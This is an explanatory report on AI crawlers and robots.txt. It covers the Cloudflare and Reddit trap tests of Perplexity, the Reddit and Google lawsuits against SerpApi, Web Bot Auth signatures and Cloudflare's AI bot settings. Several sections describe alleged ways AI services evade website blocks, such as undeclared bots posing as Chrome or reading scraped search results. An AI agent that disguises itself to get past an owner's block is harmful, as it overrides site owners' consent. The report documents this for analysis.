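NewBot appears to comply with every version because none contains a rule that restricts it, though it may never read robots.txt. Such missing rules are common in practice. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found that 467 of 569 startup websites named no AI crawler and only five blocked a user fetcher. An audit of those sites would find very few bypasses by user fetchers, however the fetchers behaved.

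Bots that obey robots.txt can also raise the overall bypass rate. All of TrainBot's 5,000 requests go to the two sites that still allow it. If those sites disallowed it too, and it obeyed, its page requests would drop to zero. The other bots' 1,000 bypasses would then be 20% of the remaining 5,000 requests, double the earlier rate, even though no bot was complying less. A rising share of bypasses in TollBit's figures could therefore partly reflect training crawlers obeying new bans, especially while many publishers are adding them.

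### What server logs cannot show

The site owner's log records each fetch of a page, but the operator may use the fetched copy many times. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one account's questions from pages they had fetched for another. The researchers put several secret codes on a page and asked about a different code each time. When a service gave the second code without requesting the page again, it must have kept the page and not just its earlier answer. A single visit from Claude-User or ChatGPT-User might therefore supply answers to one person or to hundreds, and a publisher that charges for each fetch would be paid once in either case.

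Stored copies also delay corrections. After a page changed, the services could keep using the old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to more than a day. If a newspaper corrects a false statement about someone at noon, it can't tell from its log whether an assistant is still repeating the statement at 2 p.m.

The log also doesn't show where a page goes after another company's crawler collects it. Ten of the 18 chatbots in Seiden and colleagues' experiment returned details that the websites had shown only to Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot or Brave's crawler. Perplexity's chatbot, one of the ten, gave details from Googlebot's version of the sites as well as PerplexityBot's, although Perplexity hadn't publicly documented Google as a source. Perplexity might therefore still have a site's new articles even if the owner has blocked PerplexityBot and no longer sees it in the log.

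Training is even harder to trace, because months may pass between a crawler's visit and the release of a model. Seiden and colleagues have not yet tried their method on training, but they suggest it could work if researchers left the websites up for longer and then looked for each bot's version of the details in new models.

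## Two trap tests of Perplexity

Most audits of robots.txt identify bots by the names they send, so they can miss a bot that poses as an ordinary browser and can't detect a company that gets a site's content from someone else. In 2025, Cloudflare and Reddit each set a trap for Perplexity that didn't depend on a bot's name. Each put text where Perplexity should have been unable to get it, then checked whether the text appeared in Perplexity's answers. Both report that it did. Cloudflare says Perplexity fetched the text with disguised bots, while Reddit says it came from scraped Google search results.

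### Cloudflare's unlisted websites

Cloudflare published *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in August 2025. It reports that Cloudflare investigated after customers complained that Perplexity still had their content. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set Cloudflare to refuse requests from PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and they could see Cloudflare blocking both bots. Cloudflare checked the pages in question and confirmed that the blocks were working.

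Cloudflare then bought several new domains for a test. No search engine had indexed them, and Cloudflare had not made them publicly discoverable. It disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots at the network level. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

Cloudflare's traffic data suggested how Perplexity got around the block. After Cloudflare refused the declared bot, it saw requests labelled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, sent from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare says it found the same visitor on tens of thousands of domains. It estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, which would make roughly 11% to 23% of the total undeclared.

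When Cloudflare also blocked the undeclared visitor, Perplexity answered from other sources, including other websites, and its answers lacked the details of the original pages. This is probably the best evidence in Cloudflare's account, because it connects the disguised visits to Perplexity's answers without relying on Cloudflare's method of identifying the visitor. Cloudflare describes that method only as a mix of machine learning and network signals.

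Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed the rule and blocked the bot at the network level, and it stopped again. Cloudflare did not see another visitor try in its place either time. The first result is out of date, since ChatGPT-User had apparently stopped reading robots.txt by autumn 2026. The second is more relevant to the accusation against Perplexity, because it shows that an assistant can stop when blocked instead of returning under another name.

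Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the undeclared visitor to a rule that blocks AI crawlers. All Cloudflare customers can use this rule, including those who pay nothing.

### What Perplexity's reply answers

Perplexity replied within days in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). It relies partly on its argument that user requests aren't crawling, and adds that its agents neither store the pages nor use them for training. It also says that the 3 to 6 million daily requests Cloudflare attributed to it were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers on its own servers for others to use. Perplexity says it uses BrowserBase only occasionally, for specialized tasks, and makes fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it.

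Perplexity said Cloudflare's diagram of Perplexity's workflow was inaccurate, and complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions. It said Cloudflare had accused it either because of a basic error or because Cloudflare "needed a clever publicity moment" at the expense of Perplexity, its own customer.

Perplexity's argument that the visits were user requests is a reasonable answer to part of the charge. Someone at Cloudflare did ask Perplexity about the test domains, so "crawling" may be the wrong word for those visits. If robots.txt doesn't apply to user requests, Perplexity didn't break it in the tests. But the customers who complained had also blocked Perplexity-User, the bot Perplexity uses for such requests, and they had done so at the network level, where the scope of robots.txt doesn't matter. Perplexity's argument doesn't explain why a visitor posing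 as Chrome turned up after that block.

The BrowserBase argument mainly affects Cloudflare's estimate of the volume of undeclared traffic. If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare overstated that traffic at least 66-fold, and the true amount is about 0.2% of Perplexity's declared requests. Outsiders can't tell whether Perplexity is right without more detail on how Cloudflare identified the visitor, so Cloudflare's volume figure deserves much less confidence than the test itself.

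A mistake about volume would not explain how Perplexity knew what was on the unlisted domains. Perplexity also concedes that it sends some requests through BrowserBase, and a website owner who has refused Perplexity would hardly care whose servers ran the browser. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* concludes that Perplexity's reply reframes the core claim without disputing it. That is fair about the test domains, but Perplexity does dispute the volume.

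Cloudflare stood to gain from the accusation because it sells bot management, which looks more necessary if AI companies disguise their bots. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* notes that the company had announced only a month earlier that it would block AI crawlers by default. But inventing the result would have been risky, since anyone with a new domain could have tried the same experiment at the time. The result is harder to check now. Corral and colleagues predicted that Perplexity's behavior would "almost certainly change" once they published, so a later test that found nothing wouldn't show they had been mistaken.

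### Reddit's test post

Reddit sells access to its users' conversations through licensing agreements with Google and OpenAI. Since July 1, 2024, it has served two versions of robots.txt, according to a court filing described in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026). Google's version lets it crawl the site, while the version served to everyone else disallows everything. The technical consultancy Merj confirmed the difference three days later by fetching the file through one of Google's testing tools.

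Reddit told Perplexity in a cease-and-desist letter that commercial use of its content required an agreement, no matter how Perplexity obtained it. According to Engadget's *Reddit sues Perplexity and three other companies*, Perplexity replied that it didn't use Reddit data, but it kept citing Reddit. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that these citations increased forty-fold after the letter. The increase doesn't show how Perplexity got the posts, so Reddit set a trap, which it compares to marking banknotes.

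Reddit created a post that it said "could only be crawled by Google's search engine" and was not accessible anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the text. *Lawsuit*, a news report on the complaint, quotes Reddit as saying the "only way" this could have happened was that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both had scraped Google's results. It also reports that Perplexity denied any wrongdoing.

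If Reddit has described the setup accurately, the test is good evidence that the text passed through Google, because a disguised bot on Reddit's own site couldn't have reached the post. The test is weaker evidence about who did the scraping, since a company outside the lawsuit could have supplied the text. Reddit points out that SerpApi, one of the companies it sued, lists Perplexity as a customer.

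Reddit ran the test itself and wants Perplexity to buy a license, so independent support matters. In the canary experiment by Seiden and colleagues, Perplexity's chatbot repeated details shown only to Googlebot. This doesn't prove Reddit's account of this post, but it makes it much more plausible that Perplexity got the post through Google.

### The suit over Google's lock

Reddit sued Perplexity and three data suppliers in a federal court in New York on October 22, 2025. The suppliers are SerpApi, a Texas company that sells Google search results to software developers; Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company; and AWMProxy, which sells connections that hide where a request comes from. Reddit compares them to robbers who can't get into the vault and so "break into the armored truck carrying the cash instead".

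Reddit's suit relies mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The measure here is SearchGuard, a system Google introduced in January 2025 to keep automated visitors out of its search results. Reddit is suing even though SearchGuard belongs to Google and the posts mostly belong to Reddit's users.

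The defendants challenged each of these links. Perplexity told the court it couldn't be liable for "merely buying scraped data" and called the steps between it and the alleged misconduct a "daisy chain", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports that Oxylabs said no company should claim ownership of public data that isn't its own. SerpApi (2026) said in a press release that millions of people had posted on Reddit publicly and freely, and accused Reddit of now wanting to monetize their contributions.

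People without a stake in scraping have made similar objections. In *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) argues that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit, and that users hold the copyright in their posts. He sees the suit as part of a trend toward toll booths on the open web that are aimed at AI companies but also shut out everyone else.

On July 31, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity or SerpApi did what Reddit says. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarizes his reasoning on the main disputes:

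- **Ownership.** Reddit can sue even over posts it doesn't own, because the DMCA protects "any person injured". It has also written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself.
- **A lock on public pages.** SearchGuard can count as access control although anyone can read the same results in a browser, because it admits people and keeps out machines.
- **Perplexity's role.** Reddit plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself through SerpApi's tool, which would make it more than a buyer of scraped data.

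The judge also took seriously the harm to Reddit's deletion feature. People discuss subjects such as addiction and fertility on Reddit partly because they can remove what they wrote, but a scraper's customers may still have a copy after a post is deleted. He dismissed one of the DMCA claims, along with claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

SerpApi answered in August with antitrust counterclaims. It accuses Reddit of illegally shutting out everyone but Google, and says Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could no longer index new conversations after July 2024. Rijo quotes Mojeek's chief executive, who said the change was "killing everything for search but Google". SerpApi also argues that the motive was commercial because SearchGuard didn't exist for the first six months of the exclusion. The motive could have been both commercial and protective, but smaller search engines lost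 access to a very large site without doing anything that Reddit accuses SerpApi of.

As of December 2026, the case is still running, and no court has decided whether Reddit's allegations are true. In November, Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose because the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

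### Google's own case against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, also under the DMCA. Google (2025) told the court that its results pages include copyrighted material it licenses from others, such as photographs in the information panels beside search results. It also argued on behalf of website owners in a public statement, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, saying that Google follows their crawling instructions, whereas scrapers like SerpApi "override those directives and give sites no choice at all".

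Masnick finds it hard to sympathize with Google, because it built its own business by scraping the web. But even if Google's motives are mixed, its point about choice is sound, because website owners can refuse Googlebot and have no comparable way to refuse a company that copies Google's results.

Google has done worse in court than Reddit. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that she found SearchGuard doesn't protect copyrighted work in the way the DMCA requires. She dismissed the claim over ordinary search results for good but let Google amend its claim over licensed content. Southern's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (2026) reports that Google filed a new version on August 10 with details of its licenses.

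She dismissed that version on November 9 and gave Google until November 30 to correct it. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful. If Google missed the deadline, the case is over, but no report has yet emerged of what Google did.

The two judges disagree less than the results suggest. Engelmayer distinguished the California case because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that restricted use of the content and required protection against unauthorized access. In its first complaint, Google had said little more than that it held licenses. A newspaper that simply lets Googlebot in has no such agreement, so it would probably find Reddit's argument difficult to use.

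### When a rule for the bot doesn't help

The two traps caught different problems. In Cloudflare's test, the site owner had named the right bots, but the visitor arrived without a name. In Reddit's, Perplexity could have obeyed every line of robots.txt and still had the post, because neither PerplexityBot nor Perplexity-User needed to visit Reddit at all. Suppose a newspaper disallows every bot that an AI company documents. The company could still obtain an article in several ways:

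| Route to the article | What the newspaper's log shows | What the newspaper can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own bot, posing as a browser | Apparently an ordinary reader | Try to detect it and block it at the network |
| A supplier that scrapes Google's results | Googlebot | Block Googlebot or remove its snippets from search |
| A supplier that scrapes the newspaper's site | The supplier's bot or an apparent reader | Disallow the supplier, if it has a name and obeys |
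| Common Crawl's archive | CCBot | Disallow CCBot, which affects only later crawls |

Common Crawl is the easiest of these suppliers to refuse, since its crawler, CCBot, has a documented name and a good record of obeying robots.txt. But the newspaper has to know that an AI company might get its pages from Common Crawl.

A search-results scraper is harder to block but usually gets less, because it can copy only the title and short extract that Google shows, not the whole article. The extract may be enough to answer a simple factual question, and in Reddit's case it was enough to reveal the contents of a short post. Google's nosnippet tag would leave the scraper little more than a headline and an address, but it would also remove the extract from the newspaper's own search listing.

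SerpApi now sells more than extracts. *SerpApi now scrapes any public web page* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began selling a service that scrapes any public web page and can crawl up to 100 pages per request. SerpApi doesn't state in its documentation whether the service follows robots.txt. If an AI company used the service to read the newspaper, a rule for the AI company's own bot would again not apply.

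### How large the trade is

Search scraping clearly happens on a large scale, though most available figures come from companies in court with each other. Reddit alleges that SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy together accessed almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, or over 200 million a day. Google estimated that SerpApi alone made hundreds of millions of automated searches a day, up by as much as 25,000% in two years, according to PPC Land's *Google sues SerpApi over search scraping in copyright lawsuit* (2025).

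The evidence for 2026 is mostly about SerpApi's customers. In an August press release, SerpApi (2026) claimed more than 1.5 million activated user accounts, but some may be free or idle, so the number of paying customers may be lower. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity among the customers, and reports that the company has about 42 staff and revenue of "a few million dollars".

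That revenue is hard to reconcile with Google's estimate. If SerpApi earned $5 million a year from 200 million searches a day, it would earn about seven cents per thousand searches. The revenue figure may be old, or Google may have counted many failed attempts. Neither figure measures how much scraped text reaches AI systems, because SerpApi also supplies companies that track websites' search rankings and watch their competitors.

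Google has meanwhile found a way to fight scrapers without a court order. Writing for SerpApi, Ramadhan (2026) reports in *What We're Seeing in Google's "Poisoned" Search Results* that some automated searches now receive a page that looks normal but has very different results from those a person would see. SerpApi has an interest in complaining, though Ramadhan says other search-data providers have noticed the same thing. An AI agent that relies on such a page may answer from sources that would not normally appear for that search, and the agent and its user may not notice.

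## Blocking at the network: Cloudflare and signed bots

A website owner can block a bot by refusing to send it pages, which works even if the bot ignores robots.txt. Either the site's own server or a company that carries the site's traffic can do this, but it first has to recognize the visitor as a bot. Cloudflare, the most prominent of these companies in disputes over AI bots, handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains.

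### What a block does

Suppose FetchBot, the invented user fetcher from the first section, requests /news/today.html. If the newspaper has only disallowed FetchBot in robots.txt, the server will still send the article. If the newspaper has blocked FetchBot, the server will instead reply with the error code 403, "Forbidden". Fox recommends blocking user fetchers that ignore robots.txt.

On a site that uses Cloudflare, the request reaches one of Cloudflare's machines first. That machine can pass it on to the newspaper's server, answer it from a stored copy or refuse it. If Cloudflare refuses the request, the newspaper's server doesn't have to handle it. The newspaper's log then has no record of the attempt, so the owner has to look in Cloudflare's records.

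Owners who block a bot should still let it read robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that gets a 403 when it requests the file may treat the file as missing, which leaves it with no rules to follow. OpenAI's promise not to train on a site's content also depends on the GPTBot rule in that file, so a block can't replace that rule.

### Ways to recognize a bot

The simplest way to block a crawler is to compare its user agent with a list of names. This stops ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User when they visit under their own names, but names are easy to omit or fake. If a newspaper admits Googlebot and refuses other crawlers, a scraper has a reason to call itself Googlebot.

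A server can catch this kind of spoofing by checking the visitor's IP address. An address is harder to fake than a name, because the server sends the page back to it. Google and OpenAI publish the addresses their bots use, so a server can block a visitor that claims to be GPTBot but comes from any other address. The check doesn't help if a company also sends requests without a name from addresses it hasn't published, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. An address also identifies a visitor less precisely when a hosting company uses it to run software for thousands of customers.

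Behavioral scoring can catch visitors that don't identify themselves. The software estimates how likely a visitor is to be a program, using signs such as how fast it moves between pages and whether its connection resembles one from the browser it claims to be. It usually doesn't find out who runs the program. It also sometimes mistakes people for bots. If it misjudges one human visit in a thousand, a site with two million human visits a month will block or interrupt 2,000 of them. The software misses some bots too. In the *FP-Agent* tests, Cloudflare's detection caught only one of seven browser agents.

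It is hard to say how common spoofing is. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, warns that a visitor calling itself ChatGPT or ClaudeBot "may be something else entirely". The article reports on traffic data collected by DataDome, which sells bot protection. Known Agents also monitors spoofing on its customers' sites. But such companies can confirm that a visitor is an impostor only if the real operator has given them a way to check. ByteDance doesn't seem to document its crawler Bytespider, so a site has no official way to tell a real Bytespider from a fake one. Impostors may therefore have sent some, though probably not all, of the requests behind Bytespider's poor compliance record.

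### How a bot signs its requests

The strongest check is a cryptographic signature on each request. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets a website confirm which service sent a request "rather than taking the sender's word for it", as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, puts it. It works roughly like this:

1. FetchBot's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
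2. When FetchBot requests the article, it uses the private key to compute a signature over a few details, including the newspaper's domain and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request and states where the public key is.
3. The newspaper's server, or its carrier, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. It can keep the key for later visits.
4. If the signature is valid, the server knows that it came from someone who holds the operator's private key. The owner's own rules then determine whether FetchBot gets the article.

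An impostor can copy FetchBot's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. A signature copied from an earlier request is of little use, because it works for only one site and soon expires. Unlike an IP address, a signature still identifies the operator if the bot moves to another hosting company.

The newspaper can't tell from a valid signature what the operator will do with the article. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity systems in general will show a site who is visiting but not "whether to open the door". A missing signature is even less informative, because the visitor could be a person, an honest bot whose operator hasn't adopted the standard, or a scraper in disguise. A site therefore can't simply refuse every unsigned visitor.

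Adoption of signed requests was still patchy in late 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites, was already signing its requests in August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues. Meta began signing a small share of requests from its Muse assistant and its search crawler, Meta-WebIndexer, around October 12, 2026. Meta didn't announce the change, but *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome noticed it. Three weeks earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse and complained that it didn't identify itself. The timing may be a coincidence, but signing every request would answer that complaint.

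Cloudflare also signs requests from its own bots, including a crawler that its customers can direct at other people's websites. Cloudflare lists this access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control the crawler. A website owner can therefore tell from the signature that Cloudflare ran the crawler, but not which customer wanted the pages.

AI assistants with many users raise the same difficulty. Suppose 10,000 people use one signed agent and one of them uses it to flood a ticket shop with requests. The shop sees only the agent's operator, so it has to block all 10,000 or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a scrambled account number that lets the shop block a single account. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but Rijo (2026)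 notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that its members are unnamed. A lasting ID could also help websites track people who have never logged in, especially if every site sees the same ID.

### Cloudflare's move from AI bots to purposes

Cloudflare gave its customers a one-click block on AI crawlers in July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. That December it launched Robotcop, which enforces a site's robots.txt rules at the network level. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Publishers were enthusiastic, and in Cloudflare's press release Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, called the change "a critical step toward creating a fair value exchange".

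Customers could also have Cloudflare write part of their robots.txt. By September 2025, 3.8 million domains used this managed file, according to Cloudflare (2025). A 2026 version in Cloudflare's documentation disallows eight names, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Google-Extended.

A year after the default block, Cloudflare replaced its single category of AI bots with three: Search, Training and Agent. Agent includes user fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and AI systems that drive a browser. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* also announced a rule for crawlers with several purposes. From September 15, a site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, because each collects pages for both search and training.

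Lee and Becker argued that a small site had to choose between letting AI companies train on its pages and disappearing from search. They also thought that mixed-purpose crawlers gave large search companies an unfair advantage, which tempted newcomers to be evasive. They proposed that companies run a separate crawler for each purpose.

The plan would have put pressure on Google. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If none of them had opted out of the new rule, Googlebot would have lost access to roughly 3% of all web domains. The sites' owners would also have lost their Google traffic, which most surely didn't intend when they refused training.

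### "Block" and "Disallow" after September 15

Cloudflare dropped the plan and added a fourth setting, Disallow AI Training. The settings now have these effects:

| Training setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Can read the site | Can read the site |
| Disallow AI Training | Can't read the site | Can read it for search; robots.txt asks them not to train on it |
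| Block on pages with ads | Can't read those pages | Can't read those pages |
| Block | Can't read the site | Can't read the site, even for search |

Reports that "Block" shuts out Googlebot are therefore correct. Rijo bases this on Cloudflare's announcement, and Fox gave the same warning in late October. *Block AI Bots*, a Cloudflare documentation page dated July 1, describes the abandoned plan, under which every way of refusing training would have blocked the mixed crawlers. Owners who rely on that page could wrongly conclude that they must allow training to stay in search.

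Cloudflare's "Block" setting now applies to mixed crawlers too. Before September 15 it didn't, so a newspaper could block training and keep its place in Google. Cloudflare moved owners who had already chosen Block to the new Disallow setting, according to Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*. Owners who have chosen Block since then, perhaps because it sounds like the firmer way to refuse training, risk losing their place in Google.

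In August, Montti had already reported a complaint that Cloudflare's AI block was keeping Googlebot from indexing sites (*Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, 2026). The evidence was anecdotal. The block wasn't supposed to affect Googlebot at the time, so if the complaint was accurate, the cause was probably a fault or another setting.

New Cloudflare customers now start with fewer restrictions than in 2025. A site without ads gets no AI blocks unless its owner adds them. The preset for sites with ads allows search, disallows training and keeps agents off pages with ads.

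### What Cloudflare asks of mixed crawlers

A crawler that combines search and training can't enter a site under the Disallow setting unless its operator meets certain conditions. Lee, in *Say it once*, set out four in August 2026. The operator must:

- respect a robots.txt preference against training;
- let site owners opt out of AI summaries;
- show owners which of their pages were available for training, and how their content performed in search;
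- show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

On September 15, Cloudflare labeled the crawlers from Google, Microsoft and Apple "Accountable" and let them in. It isn't clear that all three met the conditions. Microsoft plans to support the robots.txt preference only from early 2027. Until then, an owner who chooses Disallow lets Bingbot in and can't use the file to refuse training. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reported in August that no major operator offered page-by-page reports on training. Cloudflare may have accepted a commitment to build them.

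In practice, the Disallow setting is only slightly stricter toward OpenAI than toward Google. Cloudflare stops GPTBot at the network but only asks Google not to train on what Googlebot collects. However, OAI-SearchBot can still copy the same pages, so the owner has to trust both companies not to train on them. Separate crawlers help more when an owner chooses Block, because the site then stays in OpenAI's search but not in Google's. Few owners are likely to choose Block once they understand that they would lose Google search, so Google has less reason to split Googlebot than it would have had under the July plan.

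Cloudflare also writes the matching robots.txt rules, through a feature called Bot Preference Sync. Lee says that some crawlers treat a mismatch between a site's robots.txt and its blocks as a reason to ignore the file or try to get around the blocks. The feature adds Cloudflare's rules above the owner's existing ones, but an old allow rule could still cancel a new disallow rule. If the owner's file has a group allowing Google-Extended to use the whole site and Cloudflare adds a group disallowing it, the two groups merge under RFC 9309 and the allow rule wins the tie. Lee says that existing disallow rules survive but doesn't discuss old allow rules, so owners should check for them.

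### Charging instead of refusing

A site can also charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare opened Pay Per Crawl to a limited group in July 2025. When a crawler requested a page that had a price, Cloudflare replied with the code 402, "Payment Required", and the crawler could either agree to pay or go without the page. The system depends on identifying crawlers reliably, since otherwise an impostor could run up charges in another company's name.

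In July 2026, Cloudflare switched to Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. The first partners were the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com, according to The Next Web (2026). The change makes sense given Chen and colleagues' finding that one fetch can supply many answers. But while a publisher can see when its article is fetched, it can't see which answers used it, so it has to trust someone else's count. Whether payment is per fetch or per use, an AI company has less reason to pay if it can easily get the same text elsewhere.

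### How well blocking works

Blocks on declared bots seem to work, and they stopped the named bots in Cloudflare's tests of Perplexity and ChatGPT. Bots that don't identify themselves are much harder to stop, and most large websites don't appear to try very hard.

In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to the homepages of 21,491 high-traffic sites in 15 industries. About 14,000 of the sites (65.3%) let all ten in without a challenge, such as a puzzle. About 500 (2.4%) stopped all ten, a smaller share than in DataDome's 2025 test. The remaining third stopped some of them.

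DataDome sells protection against such visitors, so it benefits from this result. The test doesn't show how many owners wanted to keep the visitors out. Some would let any program read their homepage, and a newspaper might leave its homepage open but protect its articles. An owner who had blocked only GPTBot and ClaudeBot would also count as unprotected if the test bot used a different name. The test is good evidence that undeclared bots can reach most large sites, but it provides little evidence of how often a block fails once an owner has switched it on.

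DataDome's customer data suggests that a carrier's basic filter misses many bad bots. About 60% of DataDome's customers have a carrier that filters out some bots before the traffic reaches DataDome, yet DataDome classified 15.4% of the requests it saw in the year to June 2026 as coming from bad bots. Some of these requests must have gone to the other 40% of customers, and sites that pay for protection may attract more attacks than most.

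Agents that work in a person's own browser are the hardest to block. Cloudflare puts them in its Agent category, but blocking that category stops only the agents Cloudflare recognizes. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends limiting risky actions as well, for example by capping spending or asking the customer to confirm an unusual purchase. This makes sense for a bank or a shop but does little for a newspaper whose only concern is that software is reading its articles, because the agent already has the text before there is anything to confirm.

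### Who decides which bots count as legitimate

Cloudflare's policies partly support Perplexity's warning about a two-tiered internet. Its basic bot protection blocks unverified bots by default, and Lee and Becker describe losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network as "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare also has commercial interests on several sides, since it sells bot protection, arranges payments from AI companies and runs a crawler for its customers.

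Lee and Becker reply that the website owner makes the final choice. Cloudflare is also making the verification process more open. An operator has to show that it represents its bot honestly and doesn't abuse its access. Signatures limit Cloudflare's power somewhat, because any server can check them without Cloudflare's help. A university could publish a key for its research crawler, and any site could then choose to admit it.

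But many owners never change a default, so Cloudflare effectively sets the rules for them. Checking a signature establishes who a visitor is, but Cloudflare still decides whether that visitor counts as Verified and which category it belongs to. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system of passing trust along may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

*Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers backed Cloudflare's PACT protocol in June 2026. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) describes the aim as verifying legitimate visits by both people and AI agents. Such a system could spare people some of the mistakes that behavioral scoring makes. Wider backing also makes it less dependent on one company's judgment, though the makers of small browsers and search engines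 might not be reassured by a system that their largest competitors helped to design.

### Archives, researchers and small search engines

Cloudflare's settings affect some bots whose work has little to do with selling AI. The managed robots.txt disallows Common Crawl's CCBot, and the older one-click block stopped it at the network. That block also stopped DuckAssistBot, which belongs to the search engine DuckDuckGo, according to Playwire's *Cloudflare's Default AI Bot Block Is Killing Your GEO Strategy*. Playwire sells services to publishers, some of whom want to appear in AI answers.

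Web archives may not qualify for Verified status under the 2026 rules. Lee and Becker write that bots that reproduce content in full "cannot have the Verified status". Archives exist to reproduce pages in full, so a literal reading would deny the status to all of them. Cloudflare may well make exceptions. Server load would be a poor reason to refuse an exception, since archivers make up only 0.3% of the bot visits that Known Agents records.

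The main difficulty for researchers is the number of sites they need to crawl. A student who wants to collect 200 pages from each of 500 sites won't negotiate with 500 owners, and may not have time to get a small crawler verified. Cloudflare's blocks cover some unverified bots that resemble AI crawlers, so the student's crawler could be blocked even if it has nothing to do with AI.

Small search engines could get access to more sites under the new categories than under the old habit of allowing Googlebot and blocking nearly every other crawler. Cloudflare allows Search by default, which should admit a new search engine on the same terms as Google. But the new company would first have to become Verified, whereas site owners have allowed Googlebot for decades.

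### Useful visitors turned away by mistake

Owners sometimes block tools that they use themselves. The programmer Shigeoka (2025), in *Changed Cloudflare's robots.txt Management from 'Content Signals Policy'*, found that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, couldn't properly read articles on Shigeoka's site. Shigeoka traced the problem to the robots.txt that Cloudflare managed and fixed it by changing a setting. In larger organizations the cause can be harder to find. Fox advises owners with visibility problems to check for blocks that their hosting company or another department may have added without their knowledge.

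Another objection, from Manic (2026) in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, is that the three broad categories can't describe different rules for different crawlers, and that Bot Preference Sync writes them into new customers' files by default. Suppose a newspaper licenses its articles to Anthropic for training but refuses everyone else. The Disallow setting would block ClaudeBot along with the rest, and the synced robots.txt would disallow it too. Lee answers that such an owner can turn off the sync and write a custom file. The newspaper would also need an exception for ClaudeBot at the network, and someone would again have to keep track of each company's bot names by hand.

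## How site owners use the separate names

Most website owners have no rules for particular AI bots, and few of those who do set a different rule for each of a company's three bots. More of them refuse the training crawler and leave the search crawler unrestricted. Many news publishers refuse every AI bot they know of. Since late 2025, several large publishers have switched from listing the bots they refuse to listing only those they accept.

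### What the files contain

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 11,100 popular sites and found that 12.7% disallow at least one AI bot by name. Another 1.8% name AI bots only to allow them.

| Bot | Main job | Sites that disallow it by name | Sites that allow it by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 6.3% | 1.0% |
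| PerplexityBot | Search | 4.2% | 1.5% |
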